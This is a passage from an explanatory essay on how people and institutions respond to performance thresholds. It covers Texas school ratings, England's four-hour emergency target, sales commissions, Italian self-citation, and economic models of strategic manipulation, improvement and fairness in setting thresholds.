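Deming and colleagues argue that schools responded in whichever way was easiest, and that the easiest way differed at the two thresholds. Special-education students could take the exam, but their scores did not count towards the rating. A school could therefore raise its pass rate either by teaching more students to pass or by moving students who were likely to fail into special education.

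A school with 200 students, of whom 90 pass, would need ten more passes to meet a threshold of 50%. It could instead exempt 20 students who would fail, leaving 90 passes among 180 students. A school with 100 students, of whom 78 pass, would need either two more passes or three such exemptions to meet a threshold of 80%. Each exemption reduces the number of passes a school needs by half a pass when the threshold is 50% and by four fifths of a pass when it is 80%, so exemptions work better at a high threshold. It is also much easier to find three students who might plausibly qualify for special education than 20.

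The real schools differed in the same way. Those at risk of the lowest rating averaged 212 students per year group, and 56% had passed eighth-grade mathematics. Schools within reach of the Recognized rating averaged 114, and 84% had passed. In this second group, low-scoring students became more than twice as likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade. The effect was stronger where fewer students had failed an eighth-grade exam, as one would expect if schools were choosing individual students.

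At the lower threshold, schools appear to have taught more mathematics. They added some staff, particularly in remedial classes, and students went on to take courses beyond the level of the exam. When Deming and colleagues control for the mathematics courses that students took, the effects on degrees and earnings almost disappear. Extra mathematics is therefore a plausible cause of the later gains, though students who take more mathematics may also differ in other ways.

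The harm at the higher threshold is harder to explain fully. Deming and colleagues find that it disappears when they control for special-education placement, and they regard strategic placement as the main cause. But only an extra 2.4% of low-scoring students moved into special education. Students with low eighth-grade scores earned 1.33 mathematics credits on average. Even if all the extra students placed there had earned none, the average would have fallen by about 0.03 credits, much less than the observed 0.11. The placements were therefore probably part of a wider change. For example, schools may have steered other weak students into easier courses.

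Several checks support the main results. Some schools would have been at risk because of one group of students, but the group was slightly too small to count. Deming and colleagues found almost no effects in these schools, which suggests that the rating, rather than something else about the students, caused the main results. When they let their predictions vary with each year's intake, the harm at the higher threshold was larger, and college attendance fell by 2.8 points. The gains at the lower threshold were more evenly spread between weak and strong students.

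The evidence on mathematics pass rates is less clear than the evidence on college attendance and earnings, because only pass rates had begun to change before schools came under pressure. The records also cover only Texas, so students who moved out of the state are missing, but Deming and colleagues found no sign that pressure changed how many students left the data.

Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that the two effects on weak students roughly cancel out across the state, because the high-scoring schools that harmed these students had fewer of them. Deming and colleagues conclude that governments should enforce a minimum standard instead of ranking schools. Their results support a minimum standard for Texas in the 1990s. The case against the higher threshold is weaker, because much of the harm may have come from exempting special-education students' scores. If those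 scores had counted, schools seeking the Recognized rating would have had less to gain from moving weak students into special education, but nobody knows whether the schools would have taught these students more.

### Newer studies of long-run effects

Deming and colleagues compared schools under more and less pressure within one system, so they could not measure the system's overall effect. *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability* (Mansfield and Slichter, 2026) estimates the overall effect of the American programmes of the 1990s and early 2000s. A typical programme, with high-stakes tests in seven grades, increased the time students spent in education by 0.1 years, equivalent to one student in ten staying on an extra year. Students' later income and the skill level of their jobs also rose, but in most versions of the analysis these effects were not statistically significant.

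Mansfield and Slichter also looked at which skills people used in their jobs, and found no pattern to support worries about teaching to the test. This is consistent with the evidence of score inflation, because a school can coach pupils for an exam and still leave them slightly better educated.

A threshold at the bottom has benefits outside the labour market too. Eren, Figlio and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, studied what happened after a school received a lower rating, whereas Deming and colleagues studied the threat of one. Among schools near the bottom of the scale, a lower rating reduced students' later involvement in crime. Accountability pressure also reduced their reliance on welfare, at least into their early thirties. The students, more than 54,000 of them according to City Journal, entered ninth grade in South Carolina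 between 2000 and 2005.

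## What happened in hospitals, sales and academic careers?

England's hospitals work under two thresholds much like those American schools faced. An emergency patient counts as a success if she leaves the emergency department within four hours of arriving, whether staff send her home, admit her to a ward or transfer her elsewhere. The hospital meets its target if enough of its patients leave in time. The National Health Service (NHS), the public health system, brought the target into force in 2004, requiring 98% of patients to leave within four hours, and lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010.

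The hospital is the agent, and its score is the share of patients who leave before the deadline. The attribute is good emergency care, which includes correct diagnosis and treatment as well as speed, so a hospital could raise its score by hurrying patients out. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) describes strong incentives to meet the deadline. Managers could lose their jobs over long waits. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a $300 fine for every patient who had stayed too long, about twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Hospitals installed software that alerted doctors as the deadline approached, for example by changing the colour of the screen.

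### How bunching works

The NHS introduced the target everywhere at once and has no systematic records of earlier waits, so researchers can't compare hospitals with and without it. Gruber and colleagues instead used *bunching*, a method economists developed to study tax thresholds. It infers the effect of a threshold from the pile-up of cases beside it.

Gruber and colleagues grouped 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 by length, in ten-minute intervals. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), which summarises an early draft, a visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline as in any other ten-minute interval. To estimate how long visits would have lasted without a deadline, they fitted a smooth curve to those that ended within three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, which they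 assumed the deadline had not affected, and extended the curve between those two points. They chose the upper point so that the surplus of visits ending just before four hours equalled the shortfall afterwards.

If the curve predicts that 60 patients would leave during the fourth hour and 40 in the rest of the gap, but 85 and 15 actually do, the deadline has moved 25 patients into the fourth hour. In the real data, the deadline cut the time that patients in the gap spent in the department by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%. The patients it moved into the fourth hour left an average of 59 minutes earlier.

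Measuring the effect on deaths also requires accounting for the fact that patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that without the deadline, 2% of the 60 faster patients and 4% of the 40 slower ones would die within 30 days. Moving 25 typical slower patients into the fourth hour would put the death rate among patients in that hour at about 2.6%, even if their care stayed the same. If only 2.2% die, the deadline's effect on care lowered the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

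### More admissions and fewer deaths

Gruber and colleagues found that doctors ordered about 5% more tests under the deadline but gave no more treatments in the emergency department. Doctors admitted about 42% of the patients who left the department in the hour before the deadline to a ward, up from about 38%. Most of the extra patients would otherwise have gone home. The researchers found no clear increase in the time patients spent on wards or in the procedures they had there, and suspect that doctors admitted many of the extra patients only to meet the deadline. The government still had to pay for these admissions, and its payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

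Admitting a patient only to stop the clock is manipulation, yet 30-day mortality among the affected patients fell by 14%, or 0.4 percentage points. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, one-year mortality fell by 0.3 points, from 9% to 8.7%, and there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in total in 2012–13. The one-year fall was only 3% in relative terms, mainly because many more patients die within a year than within a month. If the benefit lasts only one year, each extra year of life cost the government about $43,000, roughly the most that British authorities normally pay.

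### Did shorter waits save the lives?

The deadline changed waits, tests and admissions together, so the fall in deaths doesn't show which of them mattered. Gruber and colleagues separated the effect of waits from that of admissions by comparing groups of patients.

The researchers first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Patients with the most dangerous conditions had the largest reductions in waits and mortality, but the deadline did not increase their admissions more than other patients'. The researchers then compared days when the wards were full with days when they had space. On full days the deadline led to fewer extra admissions, but its effects on waits and mortality were similar. If the extra admissions had saved lives, the fall in mortality should have been smaller on full days.

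The causes of death are also consistent with faster treatment saving lives. Mortality fell most among patients with blood poisoning, stroke and other damage to blood vessels, for which early treatment is known to help. Deaths from cancer, where an hour rarely matters, did not clearly change. About half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner. Most of the rest came from finishing it sooner, which let admitted patients see a specialist earlier.

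None of this evidence comes from an experiment, and the researchers caution in their summary on VoxEU, a website for economists, that the comparisons between groups are not causal. Patients with dangerous conditions, for instance, may have gained more from the extra tests. Other evidence points the same way but has similar limits. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on a study of five million British admissions between 2016 and 2018, in which death rates were higher among patients who waited more than five hours. Those patients may have been sicker in ways that hospital records miss.

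Even the estimate that deaths fell depends on the smooth curve and on which patients hospitals moved. If doctors had neglected patients who would normally leave within three hours, the curve would be based on distorted data. Gruber and colleagues found no sign that these patients waited longer when many others were close to the deadline. New arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours did wait longer, but they fall within the gap that the method allows for.

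The patients hospitals moved had slightly worse medical histories than the others, which would make the estimate understate the effect. If hospitals had moved mainly healthier patients, the death rate before the deadline would look too low. Doctors also had little chance to select patients, since typically only three or four were approaching the deadline at once. Differences that the records don't capture could still bias the estimate.

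Recorded waits could also have fallen because staff entered false times, such as three hours and 55 minutes for a patient who left after four hours and 20. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of the recorded waits. Each digit should appear about equally often in genuine times, whereas people who make up times tend to favour some digits. The check suggested that staff had misrecorded fewer than 1% of waits, though it would miss anyone who took care to vary the false times. But 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and they could have avoided the fines if falsifying a few times had been easy.

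False times also explain the fall in deaths poorly. If hospitals had changed the recorded times of typical slow patients, the adjusted death rate would have stayed the same. If they had mostly changed the times of admitted patients, which would account for the extra admissions, the rate would have tended to rise, because admitted patients are more likely to die. False times could have lowered the rate only if hospitals tended to falsify the times of patients who were likely to survive.

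The method also estimates only what would happen if the deadline disappeared but hospitals kept the staff and software they had acquired to meet it. The full effect of introducing the target could therefore be quite different.

### Gaming in the early years

These data begin more than six years after the target came into force. Bevan and Hood (2006) examined the first few years in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. During that period, the government gave every NHS organisation a public star rating and managers of poorly rated ones risked losing their jobs, a system Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror".

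The reported share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, the official share who left within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said that they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, particularly when they are ill, but 19 percentage points is a large gap to explain that way.

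Bevan and Hood collected reports of several ways in which hospitals met their targets:

- Hospitals brought in extra staff for the period in which the NHS measured waits. This made real waits shorter, but perhaps only for that period.
- They cancelled planned operations during the same period, so other patients paid for the improvement.
- They kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. The patients were waiting, but the clock had not started.
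- They put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, to meet a separate target for admitting patients to a bed within 12 hours.

The bunching method uses recorded arrival times, so if hospitals still kept patients waiting outside in ambulances in 2011–13, the true fall in waiting was smaller than 21 minutes. These queues can also delay help for other people, because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital can't answer another call.

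Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In those services, recorded times bunched at eight minutes and were scarce just above it, much as marks in New York bunched at the pass mark. Services also had some freedom to decide which calls to treat as life-threatening, and the share of calls they classed this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

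The worst documented harm came from a target for new patients at a hospital's eye clinic. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

These cases show that gaming happened and sometimes did serious harm, but not how common it was. The organisations under evaluation supplied much of the data, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood concluded that it was impossible to say how much of the reported improvement was genuine. The best evidence that some of it was genuine comes from comparing waits for planned hospital treatment in England with those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. By March 2003, almost no patients on English waiting lists had officially waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in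 Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Auditors found that nine NHS organisations in England had inappropriately adjusted nearly 6,000 patients' records, some through honest mistakes. Falsification would have had to be far more widespread than this to account for the whole difference between the countries.

### The target in 2025 and 2026

The 95% standard still exists, but the NHS has not met it since 2015. NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets since 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). (A&E, or accident and emergency, is the British name for an emergency department.) The target for March 2026 was 78%. Hospitals reached 77.1%, according to the health-service journal HSJ (2026).

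In October 2025, NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* included a new target of at least 85% among its priorities for the three years from April 2026. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, points out that the NHS last reached 85% in April 2021, when the pandemic kept people away from hospitals. The National Audit Office described progress since as "smaller and slower than hoped for" in the title of a press release on its September 2026 report.

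The headline figure also depends on which patients it includes. NHS Providers (2026), which represents NHS organisations, reports that 76.9% of all patients left within four hours in April 2026, but only 64.4% did when walk-in centres and minor injury units were excluded. An area that opens a walk-in centre for minor injuries can therefore raise its overall figure without treating any seriously ill patient sooner. Using the number of patients instead of the percentage can also mislead. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of patients seen within four hours, but that number can rise simply because more patients arrive.

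### Sales quotas and the end of the year

In interviews with Gruber and colleagues, hospital managers, doctors and regulators suggested that hospitals tried to meet the target every day. A hospital that aims to do this gains little by improving only at the end of a reporting period. Salespeople, by contrast, often have a quota for a whole quarter or year and can sometimes choose which period a sale falls in.

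Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that American manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year and less at the start of the next than the season alone would explain. Companies' financial years end in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of the financial year from seasonal effects, such as any tendency for customers to buy more in December.

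Oyer's pattern fits salespeople who hurry customers into buying before the deadline, but also salespeople who work hardest as the deadline approaches and then rest. Company totals can't fully separate the two. The difference matters because extra effort may bring in new customers, whereas a sale moved from January to December adds nothing to the two-year total.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, used records of individual deals at a large software company that paid salespeople a higher commission rate as their total sales for the quarter rose. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million and 20% above that. A salesperson has already sold $1 million this quarter, and a customer is willing to pay $500,000 for a system next quarter.

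| | Sells next quarter at full price | Sells now at a 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Commission rate | 5% | 20% |
| Salesperson's commission | $25,000 | $80,000 |
| Company's revenue after commission | $475,000 | $320,000 |

If the deal would otherwise fall in the lower band next quarter, the discount earns the salesperson an extra $55,000 and costs the company $155,000. A salesperson having a poor quarter has an incentive to delay the deal until it can earn a higher rate, much as the managers Healy studied saved earnings for a year when they would count towards a bonus.

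Larkin found that salespeople timed deals to suit their commission and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. He estimated that this mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. His checks did not support the alternative explanation that the company deliberately offered these discounts to customers who would not otherwise buy.

The estimate covers one company, and it isn't the net cost of the commission scheme. High rates may also attract good salespeople and get them to work harder, which would offset some of the loss. Software is also especially easy to discount, because another copy costs the seller almost nothing.

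### Citation thresholds in Italy

Italian academics need a national qualification before a university can appoint them as associate or full professors. A 2010 reform created the system, and the first round took place in 2012. In the sciences, candidates had to beat the median professor at the rank they wanted on at least two of three measures. These were the number of articles, the number of citations and the *h-index*, the largest number $h$ for which $h$ of a candidate's papers have at least $h$ citations each. A committee then assessed the candidates' work.

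Citing one's own papers raises two of the three measures. Suppose a researcher has ten papers, nine with at least ten citations each and one with eight. Her h-index is 9. If she cites the last paper in her next two articles, her h-index rises to 10, even though her work has not become more useful to other scientists. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, this resembles a trick that works on two tests at once, so requiring candidates to pass two measures protects less than it seems to.

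Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014 in *Self-citations as Strategic Response to the Use of Metrics for Career Decisions* (2019). After the reform, self-citations rose strongly among those with most to gain, namely assistant and associate professors and people with relatively few citations. A general change in citation habits would not obviously affect these groups most.

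*The Effects of Citation-Based Research Evaluation Schemes on Self-Citation Behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021), a larger study, found a more modest change. It analysed over 15,000 Italian professors and estimated that the rate of self-citation rose by an average of 9.5%, which would take a rate of 20%, for example, to about 22%. The rate rose at every rank, including among full professors, who had no promotion left to seek, so part of the rise could have had other causes. But full professors who wanted to sit on the committees also had to meet thresholds.

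In *Citation Gaming Induced by Bibliometric Evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) calculated what share of the citations to each country's research came from that same country. They compared Italy with the other G10 economies: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. After the reform, Italy's share rose in a way that the others' did not. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Italian scientists cited themselves and one another strategically.

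These increases may have causes other than manipulation. Scientists often have good reason to cite their earlier work, particularly when continuing the same project. The thresholds also reward publishing more, and someone with more papers has more of her own work to cite. Abramo and colleagues therefore control for the number of papers each professor could have cited, as well as for co-authors and specialisation. The national comparison is less reliable as evidence of manipulation, because domestic citations can also rise when scientists collaborate more within their own country. Italy also began a national assessment of universities' research at about the same time, so the qualification may not explain the whole change.

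The effect was clearer in some disciplines than in others. *The Practice of Self-Citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2020) examined articles by first-round applicants and found more self-citation in several of 24 disciplines, but a stronger link to the new rules in only ten. Together, the studies make it likely that the thresholds increased self-citation. They can't show which citations were unnecessary, and they didn't measure whether the research got better or worse.

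### Real outcomes, timing and records

Faster emergency treatment is the clearest example in these three fields of a response that improved a real outcome. The target measured time, but the evidence of benefit comes from death records, which hospitals could not improve by manipulating recorded times. Similarly, the evidence that Texas schools really helped their weakest students comes from degrees and earnings instead of exam results. The delayed eye appointments, by contrast, made real outcomes worse.

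The salespeople mostly changed the timing of sales. The sales were real, so an auditor would find nothing false in the accounts, but the company received less money for the software. Hospitals that brought in staff for the measured period also changed the timing of real staffing. Hospitals that kept patients in ambulances moved part of the wait to a place where nobody recorded it.

"Corrected" ambulance times changed only the record. Unnecessary self-citations are similar, since they raise an author's score without improving the work. In both cases, the agent could alter the score directly by editing a time or adding a reference. Hospitals also recorded their own emergency waits, but Gruber and colleagues found few signs of false times. This may be because hospitals could instead get patients through the department sooner. A scientist who needs more citations by the next qualification round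 has no similarly quick way to make other people value her work.

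## Where should thresholds be placed, and how many should there be?

An evaluator who expects manipulation usually sets a higher threshold than one who doesn't. Suppose a college has 1,000 qualified applicants, with scores from 44 to 84, and 1,000 unqualified ones, with scores from 20 to 60. In each group, scores are most common in the middle of the range and become steadily rarer towards the ends. If nobody responds to the threshold, the college makes the fewest mistakes by setting it at 52, where an applicant with that score is as likely to be qualified as not.

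Now suppose every applicant is willing to fake up to 10 points to get in, and nobody can improve. If the college keeps the threshold at 52, 325 unqualified applicants and 80 qualified ones manipulate their way in. If it raises the threshold to 62, the manipulators are instead 80 unqualified applicants and 325 qualified ones. The numbers change because manipulators come from the 10 points below the threshold, and most applicants are unqualified between 42 and 52 but qualified between 52 and 62.

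### Anticipating manipulation and improvement

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a similar result for their model, in which agents can also improve and the effects of both improvement and manipulation are uncertain. Under their assumptions, an evaluator who anticipates agents' responses sets a higher threshold than one who ignores them. Fewer unqualified agents and more qualified agents then get in by manipulating. The second effect doesn't bother the evaluator, who benefits from accepting qualified agents even if they manipulated.

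When improving is easy, the higher threshold can also lead more agents, both qualified and unqualified, to get in by improving. In the earlier example where improving was easy and the threshold was 10, agents between 3.5 and 9 improved and those between 9 and 10 manipulated. Raising the threshold to 12 moves both ranges up by 2. An agent at 9.5 now improves instead of manipulating, and an agent at 10.5, who used to pass without effort, now improves too. But an agent at 4, who used to improve, gives up. The higher threshold therefore leads more agents to improve only if more of them are between 9 and 11 than between 3.5 and 5.5.

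Alhanouti and Naghizadeh avoid this problem by assuming that the range in which agents improve is wider than the range of unqualified agents' scores. They also assume that each group's scores are spread symmetrically and that the two groups' scores overlap only partly. Manipulation takes the same effort and works equally well for everyone, while improvement works at least as well for qualified agents as for unqualified ones. The proof covers the cases where improvement takes little effort and where it takes so much that no one chooses it.

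In simulations with American credit scores, which did not meet all these conditions, the opposite happened when most of a group was unqualified. The evaluator who anticipated agents' responses set a lower threshold than the one who ignored them. This is probably because every unqualified agent who improves in this model becomes qualified, so the evaluator gains by keeping the threshold within these agents' reach.

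### When a higher score makes an agent more likely to be qualified

Shrivastava and colleagues make a weaker assumption about improvement, that an agent who raises her score becomes only as likely to be qualified as others with that score. An example shows why, under this assumption, the best threshold lies between the one an evaluator would choose if she ignored agents' responses and the one she would choose if she treated every response as manipulation.

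Suppose 500 students apply for an advanced course, with 100 at each of the scores 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75. Their chances of coping with the course are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 85% respectively. Each student is willing to raise her score by up to 20 points to get in. The table shows how many mistakes the school should expect at three thresholds, counting both students it admits who can't cope and students it rejects who could have coped.

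| Threshold | Nobody responds | All responses are manipulation | A higher score brings a higher chance of coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 135 | 215 | 155 |
| 65 | 155 | 155 | 95 |
| 75 | 215 | 135 | 105 |

The best threshold is 55 if nobody responds, 75 if all responses are manipulation, and 65 if students' chances rise with their scores. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 65 lets in the students who start at 45. Of these 100 students, 60 will fail to cope if they only manipulate, but only 20 will if they really come to resemble students who score 65.

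If students' chances of coping rise with their scores, the best threshold must lie within this range. With a threshold below the lower limit, the school would admit students who are more likely to fail than to cope even after raising their scores. With one above the upper limit, it would reject students who were more likely than not to cope even before they responded.

Shrivastava and colleagues also compare the two simpler policies for an evaluator who can't estimate how much agents will improve, and find that treating all responses as manipulation never leads to more mistakes than ignoring responses. In the example, a threshold of 75 leads to fewer mistakes than 55 whether the responses are manipulation (135 against 215) or improve students' chances (105 against 155).

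This guarantee applies to the best possible rule of each kind, and rules trained on limited data can do worse. On American income data, a rule designed without considering people's responses misclassified 40.6% of people, one designed only for manipulation misclassified 19.5%, and one that also accounted for improvement misclassified 6.4%. On law-school data, the rule designed only for manipulation misclassified 30.1% of people, compared with 5.3% for the rule designed without considering responses. The training in the law-school test gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which may partly explain the reversal. In all these tests, Shrivastava and colleagues simulated how people would respond and whether they would become qualified.

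### What a higher threshold costs qualified agents

When the college raises its threshold from 52 to 62, it still admits almost all the qualified applicants. But 325 of them now have to fake points to get a place they deserve. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost as the *social burden*, the average effort that qualified agents would need to pass:

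$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x')\ \Big|\ y=1\Big].$$

Here $c(x,x')$ is the effort of changing a score from $x$ to $x'$, $f(x')=1$ means that $x'$ passes, and $y=1$ means that the agent is qualified. The measure includes agents who don't try because passing would take more effort than it is worth to them. Milli and colleagues chose it partly because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally, and they doubt that real people do.

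If each faked point takes one unit of effort, the college faces these choices:

| Threshold | Mistakes among 2,000 applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 405 | 0.21 |
| 58 | 200 | 1.14 |
| 62 | 160 | 2.43 |
| 66 | 200 | 4.43 |

Milli and colleagues prove that if agents can only manipulate, an evaluator that starts from the threshold that ignores manipulation can't become more accurate without increasing the social burden. A sensible threshold lies between that one (52 here) and the most accurate one (62). Above 62 the college makes more mistakes and demands more effort. At 66 it makes as many mistakes as at 58, but the burden is almost four times as large.

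How far to raise a threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and who bears the burden. A threshold of 58 prevents 205 of the 245 mistakes that a threshold of 62 would prevent, with less than half the burden. Milli and colleagues give the example of an organisation distributing aid after a disaster. People who need help may find it very hard to pass a demanding test, but an easy test lets others take scarce resources. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually when agents need time to learn how to manipulate the evaluation. Self-published romance novelists, for instance, used private chat groups to share ways of manipulating Amazon's recommendations.

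A compromise can also be easier to keep to than the threshold that ignores manipulation. With a threshold of 58, 400 applicants raise their scores to exactly 58, and 225 of them are qualified. Rejecting them all would produce more mistakes than accepting them, so the college has no reason to raise the threshold after seeing the scores. At 52, only 80 of the 405 manipulators are qualified, and the college would wish it had set the threshold higher. In this example, the college would be content with any threshold from 57 to 62 after seeing the scores.

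The social burden is a less convincing objection when agents respond by improving. Milli and colleagues accept that the burden on qualified agents may be worthwhile if the same threshold leads unqualified agents to become qualified. A student who studies for an extra month also gains something besides the place, unlike one who fakes ten points.

### Who bears the cost when groups differ

The average burden can hide large differences between groups. If raising a score takes one group 50% more effort than another, and qualified members of both have the same scores, the first group's burden is also 50% higher. In the college example, the gap between the groups' burdens grows from about 0.1 at a threshold of 52 to 1.2 at 62.

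The gap also grows if raising a score takes both groups equal effort but qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer who counts grammatical mistakes in job applications. Careless native speakers make mistakes, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language. Qualified second-language applicants therefore look worse than qualified native speakers and need more effort to meet a stricter limit on mistakes.

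Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the threshold widened the gap in burden. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers assumed how much effort it takes to raise a score by a point, so the data are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The result also depends on counting the effort agents would need to pass, even if they decide not to make it. If burden includes only what agents lose after responding optimally, the gap doesn't necessarily widen, because an agent can always give up and lose no more than the value of passing.

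A single threshold can also cause different kinds of mistakes in different groups. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, the evaluator has to use the same rule for everyone, as anti-discrimination law often requires. Suppose applicants to a college are qualified if their true score is at least 52, and a place is worth 10 units of effort to them. Faking a point takes 1 unit in group A and 2.5 in group B, so members of A would fake up to 10 points and members of B up to 4. The college could classify group A perfectly with a threshold of 62, and group B with a threshold of 56.

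At a threshold of 59, unqualified members of A with scores from 49 up to 52 get in, while qualified members of B between 52 and 55 don't. Moving the threshold between 56 and 62 changes the number of each kind of mistake, but all wrongful acceptances are still in A and all wrongful rejections in B. If both groups are equally large, every score is equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, all thresholds in this range are equally good for the college. But if points become harder to fake at higher scores, the college does best at the top of the range, where its only mistakes are rejecting qualified members of B.

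Subsidising group B's manipulation can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the college will not reject anyone qualified, so it sets the threshold at 56. It then pays half of group B's costs. Members of B can now gain up to 8 points, so the college can raise the threshold to 60 and still accept everyone qualified. A member of B at 54 used to spend 5 units of effort to gain two points and now spends 7.5 to gain six. Members of A between 46 and 50 no longer get in, and those from 50 up to 60 have to fake more points than before. Only the college gains, provided it values having fewer unqualified students more than it pays in subsidies.

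### How fairness rules can weaken the incentive to improve

If the evaluator can set a separate threshold for each group, it can aim for more equal results. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh consider two common fairness rules. *Demographic parity* requires the evaluator to accept the same share of each group, and *equality of opportunity* requires it to accept the same share of each group's qualified members. Under either rule, the evaluator usually lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the advantaged one.

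Lowering the threshold can reduce improvement for the same reason that raising it can increase improvement. In the example with cheap improvement, suppose the evaluator lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold from 10 to 8. Agents between 8 and 9, who used to improve, now pass without effort, and those between 7 and 8 switch from improvement to manipulation. Agents between 1.5 and 3.5 start to improve because they can now reach the threshold. Fewer agents improve if more of them start between 7 and 9 than between 1.5 and 3.5. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that fairness rules reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group and increase it in the advantaged group when the thresholds lie in a range where the effect on agents near the threshold is the main one.

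In their simulations, about 34% of African American borrowers and about 76% of white borrowers were qualified at the start. When the lender ignored strategic responses, a smaller share of African American borrowers ended up qualified under either fairness rule than under no fairness rule. Under demographic parity, this lender lowered the threshold for African American borrowers particularly far, so many of them passed without effort and others could reach it by manipulation.

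Under demographic parity, a lender that anticipated borrowers' responses lowered the threshold only modestly. It applied the parity rule to borrowers' scores after they had responded, and expected improvement to narrow the gap in acceptance rates. More borrowers in both groups ended up qualified than when the lender ignored responses. This result depends on the model's assumption that everyone who improves becomes qualified, and on the researchers' estimates of costs and effects, which were the same for both groups.

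The disadvantaged group isn't necessarily worse off if its members improve less. A qualified borrower who used to need a higher score can now get a loan without having to raise her score. The lender has to weigh easier access for people who are already qualified against giving others a reason to improve.

### Adding a second target

With a single threshold, some agents are too far below it to try and others are already past it. Adding thresholds can give more of them something to aim for, but it can also lead some to aim lower. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) models a school that sets projects at several levels of difficulty. Students cannot manipulate, and a student who completes a project improves to its level. Each student chooses the easiest project above her current level if it is within reach, and otherwise does nothing.

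Suppose a beginner starts at 0, an intermediate student starts at 4, and each can improve by up to 6 points.

| Targets | Beginner's improvement | Intermediate student's improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 and 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

With a single target at 6, the students improve by 8 points in total. Adding an easier target at 3 reduces the total to 5, because the beginner now stops there. Adding a harder target at 10 makes no difference, because the intermediate student still prefers the one at 6. The best combination is 4 and 10. The beginner improves by 2 points less than she does with the single target at 6, but the target at 4 doesn't distract the intermediate student, who is already at that level.

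Ahmadi and colleagues show that, to find the best targets, the school needs to consider only two levels for each student, her current level and the highest level she can reach. The school can raise any other target to the next of these levels without losing any student who was aiming for it. In this example, the candidates are 0, 4, 6 and 10.

The school doesn't have to try every combination of these candidates, which would take too long in a large school. A student who starts below a target either aims no higher than that target or can't reach any target at all. Once the school has chosen its lowest target, it can therefore choose the others by looking only at students who start at or above it. The algorithm solves these smaller problems first and combines their answers. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of students.

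The conflict becomes a question of fairness if the beginner and the intermediate student represent two groups. Beginners would do best with a target at 6, and intermediate students with one at 10. If the school offers both, intermediate students improve only a third as much as they could. Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that maximises the improvement of whichever group improves least.

They also prove that if all agents can improve by the same maximum amount and there are only a few groups, there is always a set of targets that gives every group at least a fixed fraction of the improvement it could have had if the school had considered that group alone. The fraction depends on the number of groups but not on their size. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, lists tightening this guarantee as an open problem.

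There may be no such compromise if some agents can improve much more than others. Suppose two students start at 0, and one can improve by 1 point while the other can improve by 100. The first needs a target at 1. But if the school sets that target, the second also stops at 1, which is only 1% of her potential improvement.

These results depend on students having only one round to improve. If the students in the example could try again next term and kept what they had learned, the beginner who reached the easy target of 4 could go on to 10. She would still need a reason to continue, which a ladder of promotions can provide by offering a larger reward at each level.

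### A ladder without the leg-up effect

Huang and colleagues look for the shortest ladder on which agents never manipulate, eventually reach the top, and keep their attribute at or above a chosen target. Without a leg-up effect, no such ladder exists for very high targets, as explained in the earlier discussion of retention.

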